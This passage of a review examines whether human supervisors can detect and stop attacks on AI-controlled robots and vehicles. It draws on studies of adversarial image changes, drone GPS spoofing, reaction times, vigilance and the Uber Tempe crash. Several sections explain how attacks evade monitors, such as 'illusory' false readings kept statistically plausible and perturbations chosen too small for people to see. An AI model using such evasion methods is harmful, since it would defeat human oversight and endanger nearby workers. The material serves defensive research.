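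The researchers also credit human drivers with preventing accidents, but they base that conclusion on a simulated driver, a program that intervenes when the average change to the image passes a threshold. With automatic braking switched off and the default threshold of 15%, the attack caused a hazard in 82.6% of runs. Lowering the threshold to 1% reduced this to 20.4%, and lowering it to 0.5% stopped every attack. The researchers did not derive these thresholds from what people could see. The program intervened in every run of a rival attack and in only about a quarter of the runs with random noise, whereas the 30 people found the random noise easier to notice.

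Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured more carefully when people stop noticing changes to an image. They recruited 330 people online and showed them examples of altered images, including some with changes that were hard to see. Each person then judged 50 photographs of birds. A fifth were unaltered. In the others, an attack had changed each colour value in each pixel by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

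Participants spotted over 80% of the images with changes of up to 8 steps and more than half of those with changes of up to 4. They almost always missed changes of 1 step. This suggests that they weren't calling every image altered, which makes the high rates more convincing.

A change of 1 step was enough to defeat an ordinary image classifier, cutting one standard model's accuracy at identifying species in photographs from 73.7% to 0.15%. An attacker facing such a model has no reason to make a change that people can see. Redgrave and Czajka also tested models trained to resist attacks. The best of these still identified about 51% of photographs correctly at 1 step, but less than 8% at 8 steps. Training a model to resist attacks can therefore help a human overseer as well, because an attacker who wants a high success rate has to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice.

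An earlier and larger study seems more encouraging. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, recreated 20 published attacks on image classifiers and collected more than 1,500 questionnaire responses. They asked whether people could see a difference between an altered image and the original, and whether people could pick out an altered image without the original beside it. They concluded that most of the attacks were visible to people, although such attacks are usually claimed or intended to be invisible.

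However, for attacks that need a strength limit, the team used 8 steps by default, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants also did well at that level. An attacker who expects human inspection can choose a weaker setting. Liu, Li and colleagues also found a considerable gap between computed measures of image quality and what people noticed, which is another reason to doubt a simulated driver that reacts to the average change in an image.

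Some of these results may go out of date sooner than others. Human eyesight hasn't changed since 2022, but the smallest alteration that fools a model depends on the model, and the classifiers in these experiments are much simpler than the models that now control robots. A robot's overseer also usually watches moving video, which is harder to inspect closely than a photograph. In the cruise-control experiment, people caught less in video than in stills.

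### False readings that behave normally

An attack can also change a great deal and still look normal, provided that the false readings behave as real ones would. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied attackers who replace the readings that a controller receives with invented ones. To stay hidden, the invented readings have to form plausible sequences. If P is the probability distribution of sequences in normal operation and Q is the distribution under attack, the attacker must keep

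KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The attacker chooses ε, the limit on this divergence. When the divergence is zero, the distributions are identical, and no person or program using only the controller's readings and actions can do better than guessing.

Readings can be mostly wrong and still have the right statistics. Suppose a machine starts in state A in one third of its runs and in state B in the other two thirds. If an attacker always reported the wrong state, A would appear in two thirds of runs, and somebody keeping count would eventually notice. A cleverer attacker reports B whenever the true state is A, and reports A in half of the runs where the true state is B. A still appears in one third of runs, yet the report is wrong in two thirds of them. This better-hidden attack does less damage. In the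 original version of this example, it leaves the controller with a sixth of its normal reward, while the cruder attack leaves it with nothing.

In a small experiment, ten graduate-level students watched 42 short clips of two simulated systems, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. They first saw each system working normally, then judged whether the system in each new clip was the same one. The researchers did not tell them about attacks. The table shows how often the students judged the system to be different. SA-MDP and MNP are existing attacks that are not designed to keep the sequence of readings plausible.

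| Type of clip | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP attack | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| MNP attack | Not tested | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Net detection was about 47 points for SA-MDP attacks and about minus 2 points for illusory attacks. In other words, the students were slightly less likely to suspect an illusory attack than a normal run. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to spot illusory attacks. (The percentages match whole numbers of answers from nine people but not from ten, so one person's answers may be missing.)

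The controllers were failing badly while their readings looked normal. In the researchers' full simulations, the cart normally kept its pole up for 500 steps, but for only about 11 under an illusory attack. Someone standing beside a real cart would have seen the pole fall, but the students could not, because their clips showed the system as the controller observed it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested an automatic detector, tuned to raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal runs. It caught every SA-MDP and MNP attack of the same strength on these two systems. The students caught about four fifths and raised false alarms on a third of the normal clips, although they had less information because the clips lasted only 10 or 100 frames. The detector was nearly useless against illusory attacks too, flagging about 4% of them. It was therefore better than the students at spotting attacks that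 disturbed the readings, but neither could spot attacks that left the readings plausible. A person would need another source of information to improve on the detector.

### Comparing the map with the camera

Drone operators may be able to detect GPS spoofing by using a camera, as Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*. In this attack, someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals to make a drone miscalculate its position. The operator's map shows the drone in the wrong place, but the camera still shows the ground beneath it. If the map puts the drone over a junction and the camera shows open water, the operator has good reason to suspect an attack. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019), from the same group at Duke University, note that some attacks can escape automatic checks that compare a drone's sensors, so a person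 might catch attacks that these checks miss.

The group tested the idea with 36 people in a simulator. Each person completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. They also had to steer the drones around hazards and count road junctions in the camera images. When an attack began, the targeted drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off course, and an alert naming it appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. Each person received 15 alerts across the two sessions, 7 of which were false alarms.

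Participants correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and mistook 16% of the false alarms for attacks, for a net detection score of 62 points. A person who believed every alert, or ignored them all, would have scored zero, because the alerts themselves didn't show which attacks were real. Participants probably told them apart mainly by comparing the map with the camera.

Some participants also investigated by steering a suspect drone towards a recognisable place to see whether the two views still agreed, which someone watching a fixed clip can't do. Participants relied most often on distinctive road patterns, and judgements based on these were right about 86% of the time, compared with about 80% for coastlines and buildings. People with more video-game experience did better. In 23 of the 72 sessions the operator judged every alert correctly, but 12 participants lost at least one drone.

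This experiment measured how well people check an alarm, not whether they notice an attack unprompted. Participants knew from the alert when to look and which drone to check. The researchers deliberately left out lapses of attention and also assumed that the attacker hadn't tampered with the camera image. A sharp turn of at least 30 degrees is probably easier to confirm than a slow drift.

The experiment closest to a supervisor's work concerns GPS spoofing, a form of sensor spoofing. Failure-First recommends a fixed automatic rule, rather than a person, to defend against sensor spoofing. There is no comparable evidence on pressure, meaning-displacement and compositional attacks, against which the project relies wholly or partly on people.

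### Why people caught some attacks and missed others

| What people judged | Hint that something might be wrong | Attacks flagged | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtler road patches, 2.5 seconds before leaving the lane | None | Under 15% | About the same, for a clean patch |
| Least visible changes to cruise-control video | A question about anything abnormal | 0% | Not reported |
| Bird photographs with changes of up to 8 steps | Examples of altered images | Over 80% | Probably low |
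| Clips of illusory attacks | A normal clip for comparison | 32% | 34% |
| Clips of SA-MDP attacks | A normal clip for comparison | 81% | 34% |
| Drones with false GPS positions | An alert naming the drone | 78% | 16% |

The experiments differ too much for a comparison of rows to isolate any one cause. Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable, and their clearest evidence is that a visible anomaly helps people notice an attack. Redgrave and Czajka kept the task the same, and detection rose from almost nothing to over 80% as the change got larger. But people also have to recognise an anomaly as a problem, and most participants in the road-patch study did not.

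An independent source of information can reveal an attack that looks normal on the main display. Drone operators had a camera to check against, while the students watching illusory attacks had only the false readings. A warehouse supervisor might use a fixed aisle camera that doesn't feed the robot's model, and could then see the displaced barrier even if the robot reported it closed. This works only if the attacker can't alter both views, so the supervisor's display needs its own protection.

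None of these experiments compared the same people, or similar groups, with and without a warning that attacks might occur. Redgrave and Czajka's participants knew that most of the images might be altered and still missed the smallest changes, so a warning can't make up for a lack of visible evidence. A warning might matter much more for something like the road patch, which people can see but have no reason to distrust. The same is true of many attacks on a robot's instructions. A supervisor can easily read "open the evacuation route", but needs a reason to question whether there is an evacuation.

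More time seems to help when it brings more evidence. Drivers became more willing to take over as the road patch came closer. The students caught SA-MDP attacks more often in the 100-frame pendulum clips than in the 10-frame cart clips, although the two systems also differed in other ways. The drone operators who spent longer on their checks, however, were right less often (a correlation of −0.375). The researchers suggest that better search strategies and earlier decisions could improve results. But people also take longer over cases they find confusing, so hurrying them might not make them more accurate.

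### Choosing to take over is not the same as doing it

People in the two driving studies only said what they would do, which probably exaggerates how well they would perform on duty. The researchers asked them directly about danger at the critical moment, whereas a warehouse supervisor has to realise without help that there is something to decide. Participants also faced no consequences for saying they would take over. In a warehouse, a needless stop delays a delivery and may need explaining to a manager, so a supervisor with a slight suspicion has a reason to wait. The participants also had to concentrate only for a short session, and attention tends to fade over a long watch.

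In other ways, these studies may underestimate how well real drivers would notice an attack. Real drivers can feel the car move and see it drift towards the next lane. The frames in the road-patch study ended just before the drift began, so participants had no chance to respond to it. Real drivers are also protecting their own lives. A remote supervisor has neither advantage, so the surveys are a somewhat better guide to remote supervision than to driving.

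Sato and colleagues think real drivers would take over less often than their participants did, because patches on a motorway are farther away and harder to see, and digitally inserted patches may look less natural than real ones. These are reasonable grounds for expecting fewer drivers to notice the patch before the steering goes wrong, but they don't show how many would notice the car's movement a moment later, or whether that would be soon enough.

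The drone experiment comes closer to real work, because participants had other tasks and had to act on their decisions. But they were volunteers who had just finished a tutorial and a practice session, and roughly half the alerts were real. An operator who had dealt with hundreds of false alarms and never seen an attack might check the next alert much less carefully.

### How to test the claim directly

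Failure-First recommends human oversight for three attack families. To test this recommendation, researchers would have to compare people and automatic defences on the same attacks. The experiment could use a realistic control desk and a simulated warehouse, where a missed attack would injure nobody. Participants should be people who supervise machines for a living. They would agree in advance that researchers might stage incidents over the coming weeks, but would not know when or what kind.

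Each attack would need a matching harmless version. For example, in one run an attacker orders a robot to drive fast down an aisle while the barrier is moved aside and a cleaner is working there. In the harmless version, the barrier is also moved aside but the cleaner has gone home. Similarly, a fake message from an impatient manager would be matched with a run in which the manager really did send it. Researchers could then measure how often people stop legitimate work, and a supervisor couldn't score well simply by stopping anything unusual.

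The researchers could then show half the supervisors only the robot's description of its plan, and give the other half the same description plus the feed from a separate aisle camera and a plain statement of the physical change, such as "barrier open, one person behind it". Half of each group would also be briefed on how attackers mislead robots. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the extra, independent information from the effect of the briefing, which the existing experiments can't do.

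For every run, the researchers should record whether the evidence appeared on the screen, whether the supervisor said something was wrong, when they gave the stop command, and whether the simulated robot stopped before causing harm. Interviewing supervisors immediately afterwards could distinguish those who missed the barrier from those who saw it and assumed it was part of the cleaning. Better displays might help the first group, but the second would need better information about the site.

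Such an experiment needs many participants because only the first staged attack gives a clean measure of whether a person detects attacks unprompted. After that, the person knows that attacks happen. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 60% takes about 80 people per group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Testing three attack families with four groups of supervisors would therefore take nearly 1,000 people. A first study could use about 160 people to test one attack family, comparing supervisors with and without the aisle camera.

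The researchers could run an automatic monitor on the same attacks and their harmless counterparts as often as needed. They would adjust its sensitivity until it stopped legitimate work as often as the supervisors did, then compare how many attacks each prevented. They should also test the monitor and the supervisors together, since the two might catch different attacks. They should also give the attackers a copy of the control desk and let them rewrite their messages to mislead the supervisor as well as the robot. If people still prevented more attacks than the monitor, with no more needless stops, that would directly support the claim that human oversight is the best defence against that family of attacks.

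## Can a person stop a robot in time?

A supervisor who notices an attack still has to stop the robot before it hurts anyone, and at ordinary working speeds a few metres of clear floor often don't leave enough time. People need two or three seconds to notice a hazard and respond, while an automatic check might need about a tenth of a second. A person has a much better chance when warning signs appear long before the dangerous movement, or when the robot has already stopped by itself and is waiting for help.

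### Where the seconds go

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving down the aisle with the open barrier when the cleaner steps out from behind a rack. The picture has to reach the remote supervisor, who has to notice the cleaner and decide to intervene. The stop command then has to travel back to the robot and engage the brakes. The robot keeps moving at full speed until they engage, so

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

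Here v is the robot's speed, t is the total delay before braking begins, and a is the deceleration. The robot covers v × t during the delay and the remaining distance while braking.

The delays below are assumptions for illustration. The robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, about the pace of a brisk walk, and brakes at 1.5 m/s².

| Part of the delay | Remote person | Automatic check on the robot |
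|---|---|---|
| Picture or sensor reading arrives | 0.25 s | 0.04 s |
| Noticing the hazard | 1.20 s | 0.01 s |
| Deciding and giving the command | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Command reaches the robot's controller | 0.15 s | 0.01 s |
| Brakes engage | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Total delay | 2.90 s | 0.12 s |
| Stopping distance | 5.1 m | 0.93 m |

Braking takes 0.75 metres in both cases, and the robot covers the rest of the stopping distance during the delay before it brakes. If the cleaner steps out 3 metres ahead, the automatic check stops the robot about 2 metres short of the cleaner. Without the check, the robot reaches the cleaner after 2 seconds, before the supervisor has pressed anything.

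Stronger brakes barely help the supervisor, since doubling the deceleration shortens the stopping distance by less than 40 centimetres. Standing beside the robot with a stop button in hand removes the 0.4-second transmission delay and shortens the distance by another 60 centimetres. The robot still travels about 3.7 metres while the supervisor notices the problem and decides to stop it. At twice the speed, the robot would travel 11.7 metres before the supervisor could bring it to a halt, compared with about 3.4 metres for the automatic check.

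The 0.12-second figure applies only if the check detects the cleaner. If an attacker has fooled the check's only scanner, the check never stops the robot, and a late human response is better than none.

### How quickly people respond

The best measurements of human delay come from drivers of partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time is the time from a warning or visible hazard to the person's first control action. The mean was 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, such as those with a collision at most 8 seconds away. The person in the warehouse example has 2.45 seconds to notice, decide and give the command, which is between these two means.

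The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People who have more time tend to use it, for example to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so this average doesn't mean that some drivers needed 20 seconds to react.

Response time also depends on what the person was doing beforehand. The mean was 3.61 seconds when drivers had been holding a device such as a phone, against 2.54 seconds when they had not. In the few studies that compared types of warning, people responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal. Having no warning added about 0.6 seconds. This is a problem for defence against attacks, because software that an attacker has misled may not detect anything wrong, and so may not sound an alarm.

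Practice also made a large difference. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their averages probably underestimate how long someone would take to respond to a first attack after months of normal operation. On the other hand, a robot's supervisor may only have to press a button, while drivers also have to return their hands and feet to the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which moving the arms took longer than perceiving and understanding the warning.

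An average can also hide the slow responses that cause collisions. Suppose a supervisor responds in 2 seconds nine times and in 12 seconds the tenth time. The average is 3 seconds, but on the tenth occasion the robot travels 18 metres before the supervisor sends the command. The published averages also leave out people who never responded, which makes them look even better. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

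### How much the connection adds

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles about the delay between a vehicle and its remote staff. His office published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The figures give the delay in one direction only.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to US centres, 250 ms to centres abroad | Not published |
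| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

To stop a robot remotely, a person must receive the picture before sending the command back. This round trip takes about 0.3 seconds for Waymo's US centres, 0.5 seconds for its centres abroad and 0.38 seconds for Motional. The warehouse example assumes 0.4 seconds. Companies may not all measure the same thing, and a figure for network transmission may leave out the time a camera and screen need to process the picture.

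Transmission is a small part of the delay in stopping a robot, but it is a bigger problem for steering. Someone steering remotely sees the result of each correction late and may already have made another by then. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises a simulator study of added delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. Neumeier and his colleagues first published the study in 2019, and he included it in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023). Driving was not significantly worse at 150 milliseconds. At 300 it was clearly worse, particularly on a difficult course marked with pylons, though people often coped on simple or slow courses.

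The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the 2019 study as a sign that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The warning is reasonable for remote driving, but most of the companies only let their staff advise the vehicle, and the office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for advice.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues ran their own simulator study with 25 people at the Technical University of Munich. Before they added any delay, a turn of the steering wheel took about 413 milliseconds to show up on the screen, so their conditions with 100 and 300 milliseconds of added delay had total delays of roughly 500 and 700 milliseconds. With the longer delay, drivers changed steering direction more often and their hearts beat faster. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the data are compatible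 with anything from 0.7 to 7.6 times as often. The baseline measurement is perhaps the more useful result, since it shows how much of the total delay can be missed when researchers report only the added delay.

### When the model commits to its next movements

By the time a person reacts to a robot's bad movement, the AI model controlling it may have chosen many more. At OpenVLA's published rate of about six outputs a second, a vision-language-action model produces about 17 outputs in 2.9 seconds.

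GR00T N1 computes a chunk of 16 movements in 64 milliseconds, but a robot takes longer than that to carry them out. If the robot made 20 movements a second and always finished the chunk, it would act for 0.8 seconds without using a new picture. If a cleaner appeared just after the last picture was taken, the model's choices would not reflect this for almost 0.9 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would cover about 1.3 metres in that time.

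The same queue can delay the supervisor's command. If the supervisor types "stop" and the software passes it to the model as a new instruction, the robot may finish its current chunk first, which could increase the stopping distance in the example from 5.1 to about 6.4 metres. If an attacker has manipulated the model, it might also misinterpret the instruction or fail to act on it. A stop command should therefore go straight to the motor controller, which should discard any remaining movements.

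Committing in advance has one advantage for safety, because the whole chunk exists before the robot moves and a program can compare all 16 positions with a map of forbidden areas, rejecting the chunk if any position falls inside one. If a human supervisor had to approve each chunk instead, and took 2.45 seconds each time, the robot would spend three quarters of its time waiting.

### The collision in Santa Monica

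On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked, hit her near its front right headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

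The car's own software did all the braking. A remote assistance agent in Michigan became involved after the collision, contacted the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

Nobody had attacked the car, and the agent did not fail at a job Waymo had assigned. Waymo told Markey that its agents don't continuously watch vehicles and that their advice isn't meant for real-time collision avoidance (reply published alongside Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the agent's own time, and the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.

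Constant monitoring by the remote agent would probably not have changed much. At 17 miles per hour, with the 2.9-second delay assumed for the warehouse, the car would have travelled about 22 metres before a remote command took effect. The agent could have helped only if the danger had been apparent from at least that far away, and the girl came out from between two stopped vehicles. The NTSB doesn't give the distance at which she became visible, so it isn't yet possible to judge how well the software performed either. Automatic braking was faster than a remote person could have been, but it did not prevent the collision.

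### What an emergency stop does

Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the stop takes priority over the machine's other functions. The machine must stay stopped until someone resets the stop device by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

An emergency stop either cuts power to the machine's motors immediately (category 0) or brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power (category 1). A pause that leaves the motors powered doesn't qualify, because a fault or a false command could set the machine moving again.

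Both ISO 13850 and the European Machinery Regulation treat an emergency stop as a supplement to guards, sensors and speed limits. The button does nothing until somebody has recognised the danger and reached it, and as the delay calculation shows, the harm may already be done by then. The regulation doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time.

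Cutting the power works well for many industrial robot arms, because springs clamp their brakes shut when the electricity fails. But a humanoid robot stays upright by making constant small corrections with its motors, so it falls without power. As a rough guide, a rigid body with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, tilted 2 degrees from vertical, takes a little over a second to reach 45 degrees. A real humanoid might collapse sooner as its knees give way. If it is leaning over the person it has endangered, cutting the power could make it fall on them.

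A controlled stop could let the humanoid kneel or sit before the power goes off, but this requires working balance software, which an attacker may have tampered with. Cutting the power immediately doesn't rely on the software, but the robot will fall. One compromise is a separate timer that gives the robot a second or two to get down and then cuts the power regardless of what the software is doing. Existing standards are mostly written for machines that stay upright when switched off, and the International Organization for Standardization has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively keep their balance.

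### Stopping without waiting for a person

Designers of driverless vehicles deal with slow human responses by making the vehicle reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe the requirement in SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving. A vehicle that needs no human driver as a fallback must get itself into this condition before it switches off automated control. It comes to a safe stop but can't resume its journey without outside help. A remote person then has time to study the scene, and a delay of 5 or 10 seconds is an inconvenience instead of a danger. (It may be much longer if many vehicles call for help at once.)

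The companies' letters describe this arrangement in similar terms. According to Interiano, an Aurora truck that gets no reply to a request for assistance would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox and Motional told Markey that their vehicles can also reach a safe state without a remote person, and Waymo said that its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. The companies are describing their own designs, and they want to show that their vehicles are truly autonomous. All seven refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't easily check how much the vehicles depend on them.

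Having the car pull over by itself works well against an attacker who cuts the connection, provided that the car can find a safe place to stop. An attacker who jams the signal may still bring a whole fleet to a halt, which could block an ambulance. Pulling over works less well as a defence against an attack that the software doesn't detect, because the car then won't stop. False sensor readings could also make it stop in the wrong place, such as a live traffic lane misidentified as the hard shoulder.

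The right safe state depends on the machine and what it is doing. A drone may have to land or hover, while a kitchen robot carrying hot oil should put the pan down before it stops. Designers have to work out these states beforehand, because neither a remote operator nor a model that is already making errors is likely to find a good one in time.

### Which tasks are slow enough?

A person can prevent harm if the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm is longer than the total delay plus the braking time. For the warehouse robot, the average delay is 2.9 seconds and braking takes 1 second, for a total of 3.9 seconds. A sensible designer would allow much more, because some responses are slow. Zhang and colleagues discuss one earlier review that judged anything under 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that suggested 10 seconds seemed adequate.

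Human intervention works best when the robot has already stopped. A vehicle that has stopped at an unusual roadblock can wait until someone has looked at the scene. Motional told Markey that its staff mostly help vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly. The person must still give the right answer. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote agent made a mistake.

Crawling movements are also manageable. Waymo has a tool that would let specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, although by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla allows its remote staff to take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and then limits them to 10. The same idea can set a robot's speed. Neumeier developed an algorithm that recommends lower speeds to a remote driver when the network is slow. Solving the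 stopping-distance formula for v gives the highest speed at which a robot can stop within a clear distance D:

v = √(a² × t² + 2 × a × D) − a × t

With 2 metres of clear floor and the same braking as before, a robot could travel at up to about 0.64 metres per second if it relied on the remote supervisor, compared with about 2.3 with the automatic check. A company that wants people to be the main protection must therefore accept robots moving at less than half of walking pace near obstacles. Few warehouses would choose that speed for every journey, though it may be reasonable in an aisle where people are working.

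Some fast movements follow a long, visible build-up. In the barrier attack, hours may pass between the order to open the barrier and the order to drive through it. The supervisor can't stop the robot in time once it is 3 metres from the cleaner, but could cancel the drive while the robot is still collecting its previous pallet. The drone operators in the spoofing experiment also had time to steer towards a landmark and compare it with the map, because a drone slightly off course in open sky isn't about to hit anything.

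A long task can contain a very short dangerous step. A robot might stir a tank for an hour, then ruin the contents in the second it takes to tip in the wrong chemical. A person watching needs to catch the mistake while the robot is still carrying the container.

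## Can a person keep watching when attacks are rare?

People can watch a machine closely for a while, but they do it badly over a whole shift when almost nothing goes wrong. They detect fewer problems the longer they watch, miss a larger share of problems when these are rare, and pay less attention to a machine that usually works. Most of the evidence concerns signals far more common than attacks on a robot are likely to be. An attacker can also wait until the overseer is tired or looking elsewhere.

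### The first half-hour

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like device whose pointer moved in regular steps, and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

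Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75% over the session, and in the other two it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%. Those participants had about 30 signals an hour to find, whereas a supervisor watching for an attack might go a year without one.

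Researchers still disagree about the cause. Suppose a supervisor flags 85% of dangerous movements at the start of a shift but only 70% an hour later. This illustration shows how three explanations predict different numbers of false alarms:

| When, and what has changed | Dangerous movements flagged | Harmless movements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 85% | 5% |
| Later, if the supervisor has become more reluctant to report | 70% | 1.6% |
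| Later, if the supervisor has become worse at telling them apart | 70% | 5% |
| Later, if the supervisor isn't watching 18% of the time | 70% | 4.1% |

The usual measure of a person's ability to tell signals from harmless events is

d′ = z(share of signals flagged) − z(share of harmless events flagged)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ starts at about 2.7. It stays there if the supervisor has only become more reluctant, and drops to about 2.2 if the movements have become harder to tell apart.

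Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that people become more reluctant to report. In the same year, another pair of researchers measured a real fall in d′. A third pair suggested that people stop attending for part of the time, though according to the review this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two effects. The best remedy depends on the cause. A break may help someone whose mind has wandered, while someone who has become reluctant to report may need assurance that nobody will blame them for a needless stop.

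Attention doesn't always decline during a long watch. In several experiments with between 6 and 36 sources to monitor, people's attention declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. But in another researcher's experiment with three displays, the decline began with the first signal. It is therefore hard to predict how quickly a supervisor's attention would fade at a busy control desk.

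### Looking for something that is almost never there

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they have just started work. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered, overlapping pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. They were also much quicker to decide that a picture had no tool in it when tools were rare.

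It differs from the vigilance decrement in how long the target stays visible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals. An X-ray or scan, by contrast, stays on the screen until the person moves on. A robot that swerves for a second resembles Mackworth's double step. The displaced barrier in the warehouse is more like a tumour on a scan, because it may be visible on the supervisor's map for hours and still go unnoticed.

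Targets can be much rarer than 1 in 100. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players weren't professional screeners. They also had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, and a supervisor who has never seen an attack has the same disadvantage.

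Some of the misses in such experiments may come from pressing the wrong button. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who almost always answer "nothing there" can get into the habit of pressing that button too fast. When other researchers let participants correct their last answer, the participants were able to catch their mistakes. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe an earlier experiment in which making people wait before answering did not remove the effect. They also cite studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for common and rare targets and attributed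 most of the misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

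| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 s | Detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and ignored her earlier positions after each change | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
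| 1.2 s | Calculated that a collision was imminent, then held back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Switched off when the operator took over | Began to steer left |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

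The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and still prevent the collision. Drivers in the take-over experiments described earlier needed 2.72 seconds on average, so she would have had a reasonable chance of preventing it if she had been paying attention. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience. She had driven the route in automated mode 73 times and received a performance award the previous year.

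The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person had mainly recorded unusual events, but could also notice a hazard or remind the driver to watch the road.

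### When the machine usually works

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, or monitoring an automated system less than its risks require. The board drew on a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, and on earlier research in which people monitored simulated industrial systems or air traffic. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving a robot can make its supervisor less likely to catch the failures that remain. The board had already listed overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018.

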